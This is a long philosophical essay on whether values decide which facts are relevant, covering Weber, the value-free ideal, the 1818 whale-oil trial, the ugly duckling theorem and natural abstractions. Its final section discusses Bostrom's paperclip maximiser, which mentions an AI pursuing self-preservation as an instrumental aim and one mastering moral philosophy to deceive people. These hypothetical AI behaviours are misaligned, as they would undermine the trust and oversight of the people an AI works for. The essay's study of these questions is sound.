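# Whether values shape which facts count as relevant

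## What the dispute is about

Every inquiry uses some facts and leaves out the rest. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether this selection depends on values, meaning roughly what people care about, and whether the results of the inquiry do too. Most of the argument has been in the philosophy of science, but the problem often arises in ordinary life. For example, two sisters are deciding whether their father, aged eighty-three, should go on driving. They agree that he has never had an accident, that he failed to notice a cyclist last month, that his optician found some loss of sight at the edge of his left eye, and that the nearest shop is four miles away with two buses a day. One sister keeps returning to the cyclist and the other to the buses. Neither has a fact wrong, and another fact would probably not end the quarrel, since they could also disagree about how much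 it mattered.

A fact, in this dispute, is something that is the case whether or not anyone likes it, such as that the shop is four miles away. A value is a standard by which someone judges a thing better, worse or worth caring about, such as the safety of strangers or an old man's independence. The best-known statement of the gap between the two comes from David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. On the usual reading, his point is that "is" statements don't entail an "ought" unless another premise already contains one. For example, "the old man should stop driving" doesn't follow from "the old man failed to notice a cyclist" without a further premise, perhaps that nobody should impose that much risk on other people.

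Some philosophers doubt that Hume's gap between facts and values is so sharp, partly because thick concepts like cruelty both describe and evaluate. But someone can accept the gap and still take either side of the dispute about inquiry, because the gap concerns deriving values from facts, while the dispute is mostly about how values affect the finding of facts.

Philosophers also divide values into epistemic and non-epistemic. Epistemic values are standards that people think serve truth or understanding, such as accuracy, consistency and predictive power. Non-epistemic values are moral, political, practical or personal, such as health, fairness and profit. The dispute is about non-epistemic values, since almost nobody objects to a scientist who prefers the more accurate theory.

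"Relevant" also has two senses, and much confusion comes from switching between them. A fact can be relevant to a question by bearing on its right answer. The optician's finding bears on whether the father can see what is on the road, whatever either daughter wants, while the bus timetable does not. A fact can also be relevant to a goal, and the timetable matters a great deal to the goal of keeping him independent. The claim that relevance depends on values is close to a truism about goals but far from obvious about questions. However, somebody has to choose the question, and people generally choose questions because they have goals.

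### Weber on choosing from endless facts

The classic argument that values determine which facts count as relevant is in Max Weber's *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), which the German sociologist wrote when he became an editor of a social science journal. Weber argued that nobody could completely describe even a single act of exchange. If a woman buys a loaf, a complete description would have to include the wear on the coin, the baker's mood, the price of flour, the history of coinage, and endless other details. The purchase also has endless causes, and nothing in the things themselves marks some of those causes as deserving attention. An investigator who tried to start without presuppositions would end up with a chaos of statements about individual events. Historians and economists do write finite books, so something must determine which facts they include.

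Many of Weber's contemporaries thought that scholars should use laws to select facts, keeping what recurs and dropping the rest as accident. Weber asked them to imagine that psychology had already found every elementary factor in social life, together with exact laws for all of them. He thought this would help us understand capitalism about as much as a textbook of organic chemistry helps us understand how animals and plants develop. It would be a useful first step, but the same laws would cover countless other arrangements of the same factors and would give no reason to study capitalism in particular. He pointed out that even astronomers, who borrow their laws from mechanics, want to know what those laws produce in one individual arrangement of bodies.

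So the interest in one arrangement over another has to come from somewhere else, and Weber's answer was "value-relevance". A piece of reality becomes an object for social science because it connects with something people care about, whether or not they approve of it. He wrote that prostitution is as much a cultural phenomenon as religion or money. When colleagues believed that their standpoint came from the facts themselves, he attributed the belief to "naive self-deception".

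In the essay, Weber also denied that research selected in this way has results that hold for one person and not another. Scientific truth, he wrote, is "precisely what is valid for all who seek the truth". His test case was a Chinese reader who has no feeling for European ethical ideals and may reject them, but who must still acknowledge that a correct proof in social science is correct. Readers do differ in how much they care about the result.

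Because there are endlessly many facts, it is hard to deny that researchers must select among them. It is less certain that their values must guide the selection, at least outside the sciences of culture, to which Weber confined the claim. Researchers can also select facts out of plain curiosity or a taste for general laws. These can be called values too, but they look like epistemic ones, and the argument then shows only that researchers select facts according to some value or other, which few people would deny.

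Weber also allowed values to influence more than the choice of topic. He said that the investigator's point of view matters greatly in building the research's concepts, even though ordinary norms of thought govern how the investigator then applies them. This is a large concession, because a viewpoint that shapes the concepts may also shape results stated in them, and Weber said little about how to prevent this. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal drew a much stronger conclusion. Paul Healy, in *Facts, Values, and Objectivity in the Human Sciences*, quotes him as holding that the answers are already "preconceived in the formulation of the questions". This seems too strong, because a question limits what could count as an answer without settling which answer is right. For example, the sister who asks whether her father can see cyclists may get an answer she doesn't like.

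Value-relevance is easy to confuse with Weber's demand that scientists refrain from value judgements. He set out this demand most fully in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (Weber 1917), where he argued that an investigator must keep establishing facts separate from judging whether they are satisfactory. Critics objected even then that choosing a subject already involves an evaluation, but Weber thought that they had missed the point. Value-relevance explains why a sociologist chooses to study strikes, and the demand for neutrality means that once she is studying them, she must not present her opinion of strikes as a finding. On his account, she can tell a union which means would achieve its end, what side effects to expect, what else the members value that they would have to sacrifice, and whether their aims are consistent with one another. She can't tell them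 whether to strike, and recommending a compromise would not avoid the problem, because a middle position is no more scientific than an extreme one.

Weber saw that a lecturer could cheat by picking facts so that the audience arrives at his politics on its own, while claiming to let "the facts speak for themselves". He called this the most abhorrent abuse of the lecture platform. Martyn Hammersley (2017), a sociologist who thinks Weber was mostly right, reports that social scientists now widely reject value neutrality, and attributes most of this rejection to misconceptions.

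### The value-free ideal and its stronger cousin

Weber was a forerunner of the value-free ideal, though Heather Douglas, in *Values in Science*, dates the modern version to the Cold War. C. West Churchman in 1948 and Richard Rudner in 1953 had argued that scientists need ethical judgement to decide how much evidence is enough, which is known as the argument from inductive risk. Richard Jeffrey answered that scientists can assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to accept or reject them. Isaac Levi answered that scientists should follow shared canons of inference and ignore the social consequences. In 1977 Thomas Kuhn listed such canons (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity, fruitfulness) and called them values. The resulting ideal therefore never excluded all values, and Douglas calls its name somewhat inaccurate. Matthew Brown, in *Four Traditions in the History of Values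 in Science (1867-2000)* (2024), describes a near-consensus behind the ideal for several decades after the middle of the twentieth century.

Michał Sikorski's *Values, bias and replicability* (2024) defends the ideal that scientists should not use non-epistemic values when they justify their hypotheses. This is a norm, so examples of biased scientists don't refute it. It applies only to how well evidence supports a claim, so people may still use their values to choose topics, rule out cruel experiments and decide what to do with the findings. *Bias in science can and must be exposed*, an IAI magazine article, sorts the parties into "Traditionalists" and "Critics" and says both accept that values influence which questions scientists ask.

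The case for the ideal is serious. Philippe Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, lists its original grounds as the integrity of science, the autonomy of the people who use its results, and public trust. Autonomy deserves more attention than it usually gets. If a toxicologist has built her own view of acceptable risk into a finding, a voter who weighs risks differently has to accept her view along with the finding, and may never learn that he has done so. Traditionalists also point to history. The IAI article cites Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet biologist who promoted an eccentric genetics because it seemed to suit Communist values, and whose agricultural policies killed millions of people.

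The value-free ideal depends on two boundaries, and critics have attacked both, as Kevin Elliott describes in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*. One is the boundary between epistemic and non-epistemic values. Helen Longino proposed a feminist list of values, including novelty and applicability, as an alternative to lists like Kuhn's, and argued that nobody had given a good reason to count only the traditional items as epistemic. Daniel Steel replied that a value is epistemic when it promotes the attainment of truth, and that whether it does so may depend on the context. This preserves the distinction in principle, but Elliott objects that working scientists often can't tell which values promote truth in a particular case, so the definition gives them little guidance.

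The boundary between choosing what to study and justifying a conclusion seems shaky. Kathleen Okruhlik pointed out that scientists judge a theory against the available rivals, and that their values affect which rivals anyone thinks of. A defender of the boundary can reply that if theory A fits the evidence better than theory B, that remains true even if prejudice kept everyone from thinking of theory C. But scientists usually want to conclude that A is right, and a missing rival can undermine that conclusion even if nobody reasoned badly.

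Much of the criticism, however, targets a broader view, that a rational inquirer can work from facts alone and that values enter only when somebody uses the results. "Pure-fact rationalism" is a critic's description of this view, and few people would adopt the name for themselves. If Weber was right about how inquirers select facts, the view fails, at least for the study of society, because facts alone don't determine which facts to look at.

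The closest established philosophical view to a denial that values shape relevance is probably the idea that science is objective when it faithfully describes the facts, whoever is looking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, few philosophers have fully endorsed this idea, though it recurs in the work of Rudolf Carnap, Carl Hempel, Karl Popper and Hans Reichenbach. In *Philosophy and Logical Syntax* (1935), Carnap argued that a value statement such as "killing is evil" is really a command in a misleading grammatical form, and so is neither true nor false. Even if value statements aren't knowledge, people may still need values to pursue knowledge. Otto Neurath, Carnap's colleague in the Vienna Circle, also held a form of non-cognitivism, the view that value statements don't express knowledge. Yet according to Brown, he thought social science needs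 political ends to guide it. He dismissed the idea that social science could supply those ends by itself, free of values, as "pseudo-rationalism".

Today's defenders of the value-free ideal are even further from pure-fact rationalism. Sikorski restricts his claim to justification, and Stamenkovic asks only that scientists minimise the influence of non-scientific values when they accept or reject claims. An argument can therefore refute pure-fact rationalism without refuting the value-free ideal, as Weber's argument about endless facts does.

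### Three claims that people run together

The conceptual claim is that values *must* enter inquiry, because nobody could inquire without them. The empirical claim is that values *do* change results, so that people with different values come to different conclusions. The normative claim is that scientists *should* sometimes let non-epistemic values affect their conclusions. Writers on both sides move from one claim to another without much warning, though none can safely be inferred from another.

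Weber accepted that values must enter research and still expected its results to hold for everyone. Some drug companies skew their trials, but nobody thinks this makes it acceptable. Feminist scholars from the 1980s onwards showed that sexist assumptions had shaped careful, mainstream research. Douglas, who rejects the value-free ideal, concedes that such findings cannot refute it on their own. One could respond to them by trying harder to keep values out. Her own objection is normative and would apply even if every scientist obeyed the ideal perfectly.

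Even if scientists can't keep values out of their work, it may still make sense to ask them to try. This depends partly on where values are unavoidable. Values have to guide the choice of topic, but that doesn't justify letting them sway the conclusions. And even if values always influence the conclusions to some degree, people sensibly pursue many goals they can't fully reach, as surgeons do when they scrub for an operating theatre that is never perfectly sterile. Critics would do better to argue that pursuing value-free science does harm, for instance because scientists who believe they have removed their values have only stopped noticing them. That may well be true in some fields, but it is an empirical claim and would need evidence from actual research.

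Most philosophers of science now reject the value-free ideal. Elliott, himself a critic of the ideal, calls this the dominant position in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* (2025), and defenders of the ideal largely agree. Maksim Karliuk, in *What is the value free ideal* (2025), describes a near consensus against it, but argues that scientists should keep it as a constraint on when they resort to non-epistemic values and which ones they choose. Sikorski grants that his colleagues widely consider the ideal obsolete, but argues that anyone who lets such values into justification will end up having to excuse the biased methods behind the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings do not hold up when other researchers repeat the work.

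The majority is divided over what should replace the ideal. Elliott would like to drop the old debate and ask how scientists can manage values responsibly. He also cites a 2024 proposal by Philip Kitcher that epistemic values should outrank all others in a scientist's scheme of values, which seems close to the old ideal without its absolute ban. In a call for papers with a February 2026 deadline, the American Philosophical Quarterly's editors invited authors to match ideals to the different jobs that science does, such as curiosity-driven research or support for regulators. They left open that the value-free ideal might be right for some of those jobs.

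## Whether a whale is a fish

People have to sort things into kinds before they can count or compare them, so sorting is a good first place to look for the influence of values. In December 1818, a New York jury had to decide whether a whale is a fish. To protect buyers from contaminated oil, state law required inspectors to check and brand all "fish oil" sold in New York, and it set a penalty of $25 for each uninspected barrel. Samuel Judd, a merchant, had bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil, and James Maurice, a fish-oil inspector, sued him for the penalty. As the Historical Society of the New York Courts recounts in *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Judd replied that the law didn't apply because his barrels held whale oil.

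Both sides had money at stake. Marcus (2018), in *Whales on trial*, says that Maurice wanted the inspection fees and that the leather tanners, who used whale oil, wanted it inspected. Merchants like Judd wanted to sell it without inspection.

Judd's best witness was Samuel Mitchill, a physician, former senator and one of the country's leading naturalists. He testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man", and that only politicians and lawyers still pretended otherwise. He was still arguing the point in 1820, when someone put a dead right whale on show near New York. In a letter reprinted in Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018), he told visitors to look for eyelids as distinct as a cow's, a passage for hearing, and flippers with a shoulder blade, a wrist and an imperfect hand inside, like a man's hand in a mitten. He thought these and a few other points would settle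 the question for ever.

According to Lateral Magazine's *When whales were fish*, Maurice's lawyers, William Sampson and a Mr Anthon, admitted that science counted whales as mammals but argued that a court should read a statute in its ordinary sense. A leather dealer testified that he took "fish oil" to mean every kind of marine oil. Another witness had known of frauds in whale oil and thought it needed inspecting. The lawyers also played on the jury's fears. Shapiro, in a review of *Trying Leviathan*, reports that Anthon imagined Mitchill using the same reasoning to prove that an orangutan was a man and could vote.

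Practical men didn't all agree with Maurice. Preserved Fish, a veteran whaling captain, said his own observations had led him to think whales weren't fish. Oil traders also distinguished whale oil from fish oil. *Book Review* (2008), on the exploration blog Time to Eat the Dogs, explains that whalers boiled blubber into a fairly clean oil, while fish oil was a stinking mixture of oil, blood and scum that went mostly to tanneries. D. Graham Burnett, the historian whose book *Trying Leviathan* (2007) brought the trial back to notice, divides the people with a claim to know about whales into ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists, whalemen and merchants. Burnett (2009) says that each group had a plausible account of what whales were, one that suited its occupation.

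The jury took fifteen minutes to find for Maurice. Judd asked for a new trial, but the judge put off his decision because the legislature was considering a new bill. Whale-oil merchants lobbied successfully for an exemption, and the new act limited inspection to fish liver oil. The judge took this change as a sign that the old law had covered whale oil, and refused Judd a new trial. Maurice then resigned because the post was no longer worth enough to him.

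The legislature ended the quarrel without ruling on what a whale is. It only had to decide which oils to inspect, which was what the trial had indirectly been about. The pseudonymous blogger tsvibt (2025), in *Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries*, similarly treats the question "Is an embryo a person?" as a proxy for several practical questions, such as whether the law should allow people to discard embryos in vitro. If the oil law was meant to protect buyers, then the frauds in whale oil were highly relevant to it and the whale's eyelids were not.

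But the jury also had to decide what New Yorkers meant by "fish oil", and the answer didn't depend on what anyone wanted. A juror who hated inspections could still have concluded that the term covered whale oil. So the trial is fairly clear evidence that the purpose of a classification affects which facts are relevant to it, but weaker evidence that the jurors' own values decided the verdict.

### Scoring a whale

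Naturalists also disagreed about how to classify whales. Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish founder of modern classification, at first grouped them with the fishes. He knew they had lungs and breasts and gave birth to live young, but gave more weight to how they looked and where they lived. He later moved them to the mammals because they suckle their young. His French rival Mathurin-Jacques Brisson knew much the same anatomy but gave whales their own class because they never leave the water. The historian Harriet Ritvo (2009), in *All the Fish of the Sea*, notes that experts of the period often disagreed about which characteristics should come first, for instance whether a kangaroo's pouch mattered more than how it moved.

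It might seem fairer to give no characteristic priority and simply count. Here is a small example with six yes-or-no features.

| Feature | Whale | Herring | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in water | yes | yes | no |
| Has fins | yes | yes | no |
| Is streamlined | yes | yes | no |
| Breathes air | yes | no | yes |
| Is warm-blooded | yes | no | yes |
| Gives milk | yes | no | yes |

The whale matches the herring on the first three features and the horse on the last three, so the two are tied. Anyone can break the tie by adding a row. If Mitchill adds "has eyelids", the whale matches the horse on four features and the herring on three. Sampson could restore the tie by adding "has no hind legs to walk on". Every row is true, but the result depends on who writes the list and when they stop.

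The obvious remedy is to list every feature there is, so that nobody can stack the list. Unfortunately, this makes things worse.

### The ugly duckling theorem

In the 1960s Satosi Watanabe, a theorist of pattern recognition, proved that if every possible feature counts equally, any two different things are as similar as any other two. He called this the ugly duckling theorem, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans.

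To prove this, suppose somebody can tell apart *n* kinds of object. A predicate is anything that is true or false of each kind, such as "lives in water", and two predicates count as one if they are true of exactly the same kinds. Specifying a predicate therefore means answering yes or no for each of the *n* kinds, so there are 2ⁿ predicates.

Any two different kinds, A and B, share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, because a predicate true of both can be either true or false of each of the other *n* − 2 kinds. The number is therefore the same for every pair. By the same reasoning, 2ⁿ⁻² predicates are true of A but not B, and another 2ⁿ⁻² are true of B but not A, so counting differences doesn't help either.

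With the whale, the herring and the horse, *n* is 3 and there are eight predicates. One is true of none of the animals, three are true of exactly one, three are true of exactly two, and one is true of all three. Each pair of animals shares two predicates, the one true of only that pair and the one true of all three animals. This includes the herring and the horse, although they matched on nothing in the table.

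The table's six features amount to only two predicates here, since the first three are all true of exactly the whale and the herring, and the last three of exactly the whale and the horse. In a world with more animals, the features in each group would not all be true of the same ones. A crab, for example, lives in water but has no fins. Allowing for every combination of the six features gives 2⁶, or 64, possible kinds of animal. There are then 2⁶⁴ predicates, and any two different kinds share 2⁶² of them, which is about 4.6 quintillion. The pattern-recognition blog 37steps sets out the theorem in this form, and says that a classifier needs somebody with a good idea of which features to choose.

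Most people will object, surely rightly, that "is a herring or a horse" isn't a real feature, but a rule for telling real features from fake ones is harder to find than it looks. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong allowed "and" properties, such as being red and square, if something has them, but ruled out "or" properties. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, argues, following John Bacon, that this rules out far too much. "Red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and square". That makes red an "or" property, which Armstrong's rule forbids unless its two halves are the same property. The same reasoning applies to square, so if anything is both red and square, redness and squareness are one property. Generalized, the argument implies that nothing could have more than one property, and that any two different things would have none in common.

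Blumson concludes that philosophers should keep all the properties and give them different weights. He leaves open where the weights come from. Nelson Goodman thought they reflect how important a property is to somebody, while David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others.

The theorem proves that similarity needs a weighting of features, but not that the weighting has to come from moral or practical values. Evolution might have built the weights into human eyes, or they might come from the aim of predicting as much as possible, which is an epistemic value. Lewis may also be right that the world supplies them.

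### Who supplies the weights

The philosopher of biology John Dupré, in *Are Whales Fish?*, denies that scientists ever discovered that whales aren't fish. On his account, "whale" and "fish" are words of ordinary language, and neither matches a group that biologists have much use for. Because dolphins are small, most people don't call them whales, yet they are more closely related to toothed whales than toothed whales are to baleen whales. The supposedly scientific definition of "fish" includes cold blood and gills, but some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than their surroundings, and one lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills.

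Dupré grants that whales are not fish now, because nearly all educated speakers refuse to call them that. But he thinks they used to be fish, and that people changed how they used the word for the bad reason that a mammal can't also be a fish. Parents could just as well teach their children that whales are mammalian fish. He doesn't think everyday groupings are arbitrary, though. Onions form a real class for a cook, even if botanists have no reason to group them together.

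Dupré is convincing about the word "fish". Mitchill's anatomical evidence showed that whales resemble horses in many surprising ways, but it couldn't show that the word had always meant "fish that aren't mammals". However, this doesn't settle whether one way of grouping animals can be better than another.

The blogger Scott Alexander used the whale as an example in *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014), an essay mainly about how to classify transgender people. He imagined a time traveller telling King Solomon that a whale is not a *dag*, the Hebrew for fish, but a *behemah*, a land beast. Solomon is unimpressed, because he has one ministry for *dag* and another for *behemah*, and whales belong with the *dag* ministry, whose officials have boats. Alexander concluded that a category can suit a purpose well or badly, but that drawing its boundary differently isn't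 a factual mistake.

In *Are some categories ("whales as mammals") more useful than others*, an online discussion of Alexander's essay, a critic objected that categories "made for man" are not conducive to knowledge. One of Alexander's defenders replied that a Ministry of Mammals would have served Solomon badly, and that categories can be made for people without being completely arbitrary. This reply seems right, but it leaves open how much freedom people have in choosing categories.

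Zack Davis, a programmer who has written a long series of replies to Alexander, gives perhaps the most careful answer. He pictures each animal as a point in a space with one dimension for every feature. People's values affect which dimensions they look at, because people care about predicting different things. But once they have chosen the dimensions, how the animals cluster doesn't depend on what anyone wants. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (Davis 2019), he grants the obvious similarities that lead people to group dolphins with fish. He sees no contradiction in dolphins clustering with fish on the features that matter for swimming and with mammals on many others.

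Davis's view also explains what is wrong with a gerrymandered category. Suppose Judd had defined "fish oil" as all marine oil except the three barrels in his shop. An official could use the word that way, but anyone who relied on it would be worse at finding dirty oil. Davis compares such definitions to lying, since a category that misplaces one barrel in ten can mislead a buyer as much as a seller who lies about one barrel in ten. The comparison fails if the seller has announced the odd definition, because the buyer can then allow for it.

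The clusters still depend heavily on which features are chosen, and Davis's division of labour can understate this. The number 2 belongs with 3 if the feature is size, but with 12,342 if the feature is being even. Sorting methods also need a measure of distance, and many require someone to specify how many groups to look for. The world determines the clusters only after somebody has made these choices.

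In June 2021 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, wrote a half-joking Twitter thread defending the old use of "fish", which includes dolphins. Davis's *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021) quotes him as saying that the word naturally means "all the swimmy creatures" and that "this isn't about who the fish's uncle is". His case was better than his tone suggested, because people who exclude dolphins because of their ancestry usually still count sharks as fish, yet a guppy is more closely related to a dolphin than to a shark.

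Davis accepted that "fish" could have a second, broader meaning, much as "water" sometimes includes ice, but he objected that Soares had treated ancestry as trivia. Genes help to cause nearly everything else about an animal, so close relatives tend to be alike in ways that nobody has yet checked. Someone who learns only that dolphins descend from land mammals can guess that they have warm blood, breathe air and nurse their young. Davis's *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021) addresses the complaint that biologists arbitrarily picked ancestry over features that matter to ordinary people. If ancestry predicts much more than any other single feature, the complaint loses most of its force, at least for people who want to predict many things about animals, which a fisherman choosing a net may not need to do.

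### Groupings that anyone would need

This gives the pure-fact rationalist a better reply than insisting that whales aren't fish. Perhaps some groupings predict so much that almost any inquirer would end up with them, whatever the inquirer cared about. Values would then explain why people study animals, but they would not be needed to explain why they arrive at the idea of a mammal.

The reply depends on how data reduction works. Data reduction is any step that replaces the many features of a thing with a few, as people do when they classify, measure or take an average. For example, ten tosses of a coin can come out in 1,024 different sequences but give only eleven possible totals of heads. If the tosses are independent and all have the same chance of heads, the total contains all the information the tosses provide about whether the coin is biased, so someone who records only the total loses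 nothing relevant to that question. But someone who suspects the tosser of a trick, such as making heads and tails alternate, needs the order, which can't be recovered from the total. How good a reduction is therefore depends on the question, but for a given question it isn't a matter of taste.

The researcher John Wentworth has tried to turn this into a general theory of concepts, which he calls natural abstractions. He proposes that a good concept works like the coin's bias. Once someone knows the bias, the first five tosses don't help them predict the next five. Similarly, once someone knows what trees are like in general, they can learn little more about one tree by examining another far away. Wentworth hypothesizes that the world contains a limited number of such summaries, and that very different minds would tend to find the same ones.

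In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem that supports part of this. It concerns summaries of a system that pass two tests. First, the summary must account for all the connections between the system's parts, so that someone who knows it learns nothing about one part from another. Second, separate parts of the system must each be enough to work out the summary. The coin's bias roughly passes both tests if there are thousands of tosses, because either half of them is enough to estimate it. Wentworth and Lorell showed that if one observer has a summary that passes both tests, any other observer who makes the same predictions, and whose own summary passes the first test, must have the same information in some form. If the summaries pass the tests only approximately, the result still holds approximately.

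Mitchill's evidence looks rather good in this light. The eyelids, the ear and the bones of the flipper were separate evidence that the whale is a mammal, and a visitor who examined any of them could have made a fair guess about the others. One would expect this if "mammal" is a grouping that students of anatomy would find whatever their politics or trade.

The theorem's scope is less clear. It assumes two observers who already make the same predictions about the same observations, so it can't explain why they observe those things and not others. An anatomist with a knife and an inspector with a barrel don't meet that assumption. The theorem also doesn't establish how many everyday concepts pass the tests. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner complained that Wentworth's main claims lacked proofs and that few experiments had tested them. The later theorem answers only part of that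 criticism, since whether different minds converge is an empirical question.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it may allow too many groupings to settle a case like Judd's. Fast swimmers tend to have similar shapes because water resists them in the same way, so "streamlined swimmer" may be as natural a grouping as "mammal", and the whale belongs to both. Even if the New York legislature had known all about both groupings, it would still have had to find out whether either had anything to do with dirty oil.

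## The paperclip maximiser and whether intelligence settles what matters

A legislature that knew every fact about whales would still need a purpose to pick out the facts that mattered. A much more intelligent inquirer might avoid this problem by working out what is worth caring about along with everything else, so that the facts alone would guide it. The paperclip maximiser is the best-known thought experiment against this idea.

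In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) described an artificial intelligence whose only final goal, meaning the only goal it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might know more physics, economics and psychology than any human being, and it would use all that knowledge to make paperclips. Bostrom also imagined agents that want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. By "intelligence" he roughly means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent can have plenty of that skill and still aim at something silly.

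Bostrom's general claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other.

The word "nearly" is necessary. Bostrom allowed that a very stupid system might have no room for a very complicated goal, and that a clever one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), his Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong wrote that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". For example, an agent can't function if it needs twenty years to check what its goal is. Armstrong therefore set aside goals that are too complex to use or that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and claimed that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or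 less any other goal.

Armstrong argues mainly by working out what someone would have to believe in order to deny this. Suppose that no efficient agent could have some goal G. Then a human society that badly wanted to design an efficient agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources, and no course of evolution or training could produce one. A well-equipped society that was itself highly motivated to achieve G would also be unable to do so. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature, and he seems to be right, since people will work ingeniously at almost anything if the reward is large enough.

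Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, makes a similar argument. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. The same reasoning would serve an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake, so such an agent should be possible too. The example shows that planning for paperclips is no harder than planning for anything else. It may not show that a mind could understand everything and still want paperclips, which is what most critics doubt.

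### Possible, easy and likely

Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form holds that some possible agent pursues a given goal. The strong form adds that this agent need not be any more complicated or twisted than the goal itself requires. Neither form includes the further claim that agents with strange goals are as likely to arise as any others. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

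*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses defenders of the orthogonality thesis of arguing that intelligence and motivation could be almost unrelated and then writing as if we should expect them to be. This is a fair complaint against anyone who treats the paperclip maximiser as a forecast. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) defines the weak and strong theses differently. Its weak thesis is that each pairing of intelligence and goal can survive in some environment, and its strong thesis is that each pairing can survive in any environment.

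The weak form is enough to answer whether knowledge settles what matters. If even one paperclip maximiser is possible, an agent can know everything and still care about the wrong things, however rare such agents may be.

### What a survey is worth

Decision theorists have a measure of how relevant a piece of information is to a goal. *Information Systems in Management Science* defines the value of information as the value of the outcome with the information minus the value of the outcome without it, and warns that businesses find this extremely hard to calculate. It is easier with an invented example. The formula is:

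Value of information = E[max over *a* of E(U | *a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E(U | *a*)

*a* is an action, *s* is what the information turns out to be, U measures how much the agent values the outcome, and E is an average weighted by probability. The first term is the value the agent can expect if it learns *s* before choosing an action. The second is the value it can expect if it has to choose without learning *s*.

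Suppose two agents each own a field, and each believes there is a 0.5 probability of iron underneath. Digging costs 4. The first agent wants iron and values it at 10. If it digs without further information, it can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, which is better than the 0 it gets by not digging. With a perfectly reliable survey, it would dig only when there was iron, gaining 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3. The survey is therefore worth 3 − 1 = 2, because half the time it saves the agent from spending 4 on a useless hole.

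The second agent has no use for iron. Digging would lower its payoff by 4 whether or not there is iron, so it never digs, and the survey is worth 0 to it. But if both agents read the survey and it reports iron, both will believe that there is iron. Their values affect whether the survey was worth reading, but not what it is evidence for. The survey is relevant for both agents in the first sense, because it bears on whether there is iron, but in the second sense it is relevant only for the agent that wants iron.

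Evidence can be useless even to an agent that cares a great deal about the subject. Suppose the survey is right only 55 per cent of the time. A favourable report raises the first agent's probability of iron to 0.55, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.45. Even at 0.45, digging has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent digs whatever the survey reports, and the survey can't improve its decision.

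Some comparisons between pieces of information don't depend on goals. If one survey is a blurred copy of another, and both are free, nobody has a reason to prefer the blurred one. But we can't compare an iron survey with a bus timetable this way, and most choices about what to find out are between things as different as these.

In practice, agents with different goals would often want the same information. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, are useful for almost any final goal, an idea he calls instrumental convergence. Arbital uses this idea to answer the objection that a paperclip maximiser would be held back by its lack of curiosity. If research into electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a good enough planner would see this and do the research. So the maximiser and a medical researcher might read many of the same physics books.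 They would differ much more about a trial of a new painkiller, which would interest the maximiser only if it affected the supply of paperclips.

### Valuing every bit alike

Valuing every bit of information equally, as a way to avoid relying on goals, would make trivial facts count as much as important ones. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning whether a new drug cures a disease might provide one bit, the same as learning whether a lawn has an odd number of blades of grass. If the exact number of blades could be any of a million equally likely figures, learning it would provide about twenty bits, so an agent that followed this rule would have no reason to prefer testing twenty possible cures to counting the grass on one lawn.

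Treating all bits equally is therefore itself a value, and one that nobody holds. Preferring information that explains or predicts many other things replaces equal treatment with an epistemic value. By this standard, a cure matters more than the count from one lawn, because the cure may reveal how a whole family of diseases works, while the count is little help even with the next lawn. This preference is much closer to what scientists mean by curiosity, and it resembles the case for grouping whales by ancestry. But it would also rank a cure that nobody can explain below an elegant theorem with no uses, and patients would probably reject that ranking.

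### Whether enough intelligence would find moral facts

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or wants. Some of them expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to discover these truths and act on them. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a blogger who puts the probability of moral realism at about 85 per cent gives the orthogonality thesis only about even odds. The blogger argues that a superintelligent agent would have to master mathematics, and that if it can discover abstract facts of that kind, it should be able to discover moral ones too.

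The blogger's main example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. According to the blogger, a fully rational man would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and a brilliant paperclip maximiser would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. Being able to imagine a brilliant maximiser that still values paperclips proves little, since people can also imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution.

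The blogger also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it odd that the maximiser would master human moral philosophy in order to deceive people better, yet never use it to question its own goal. Aaronson acknowledges that this is possible but denies "that it's trivial."

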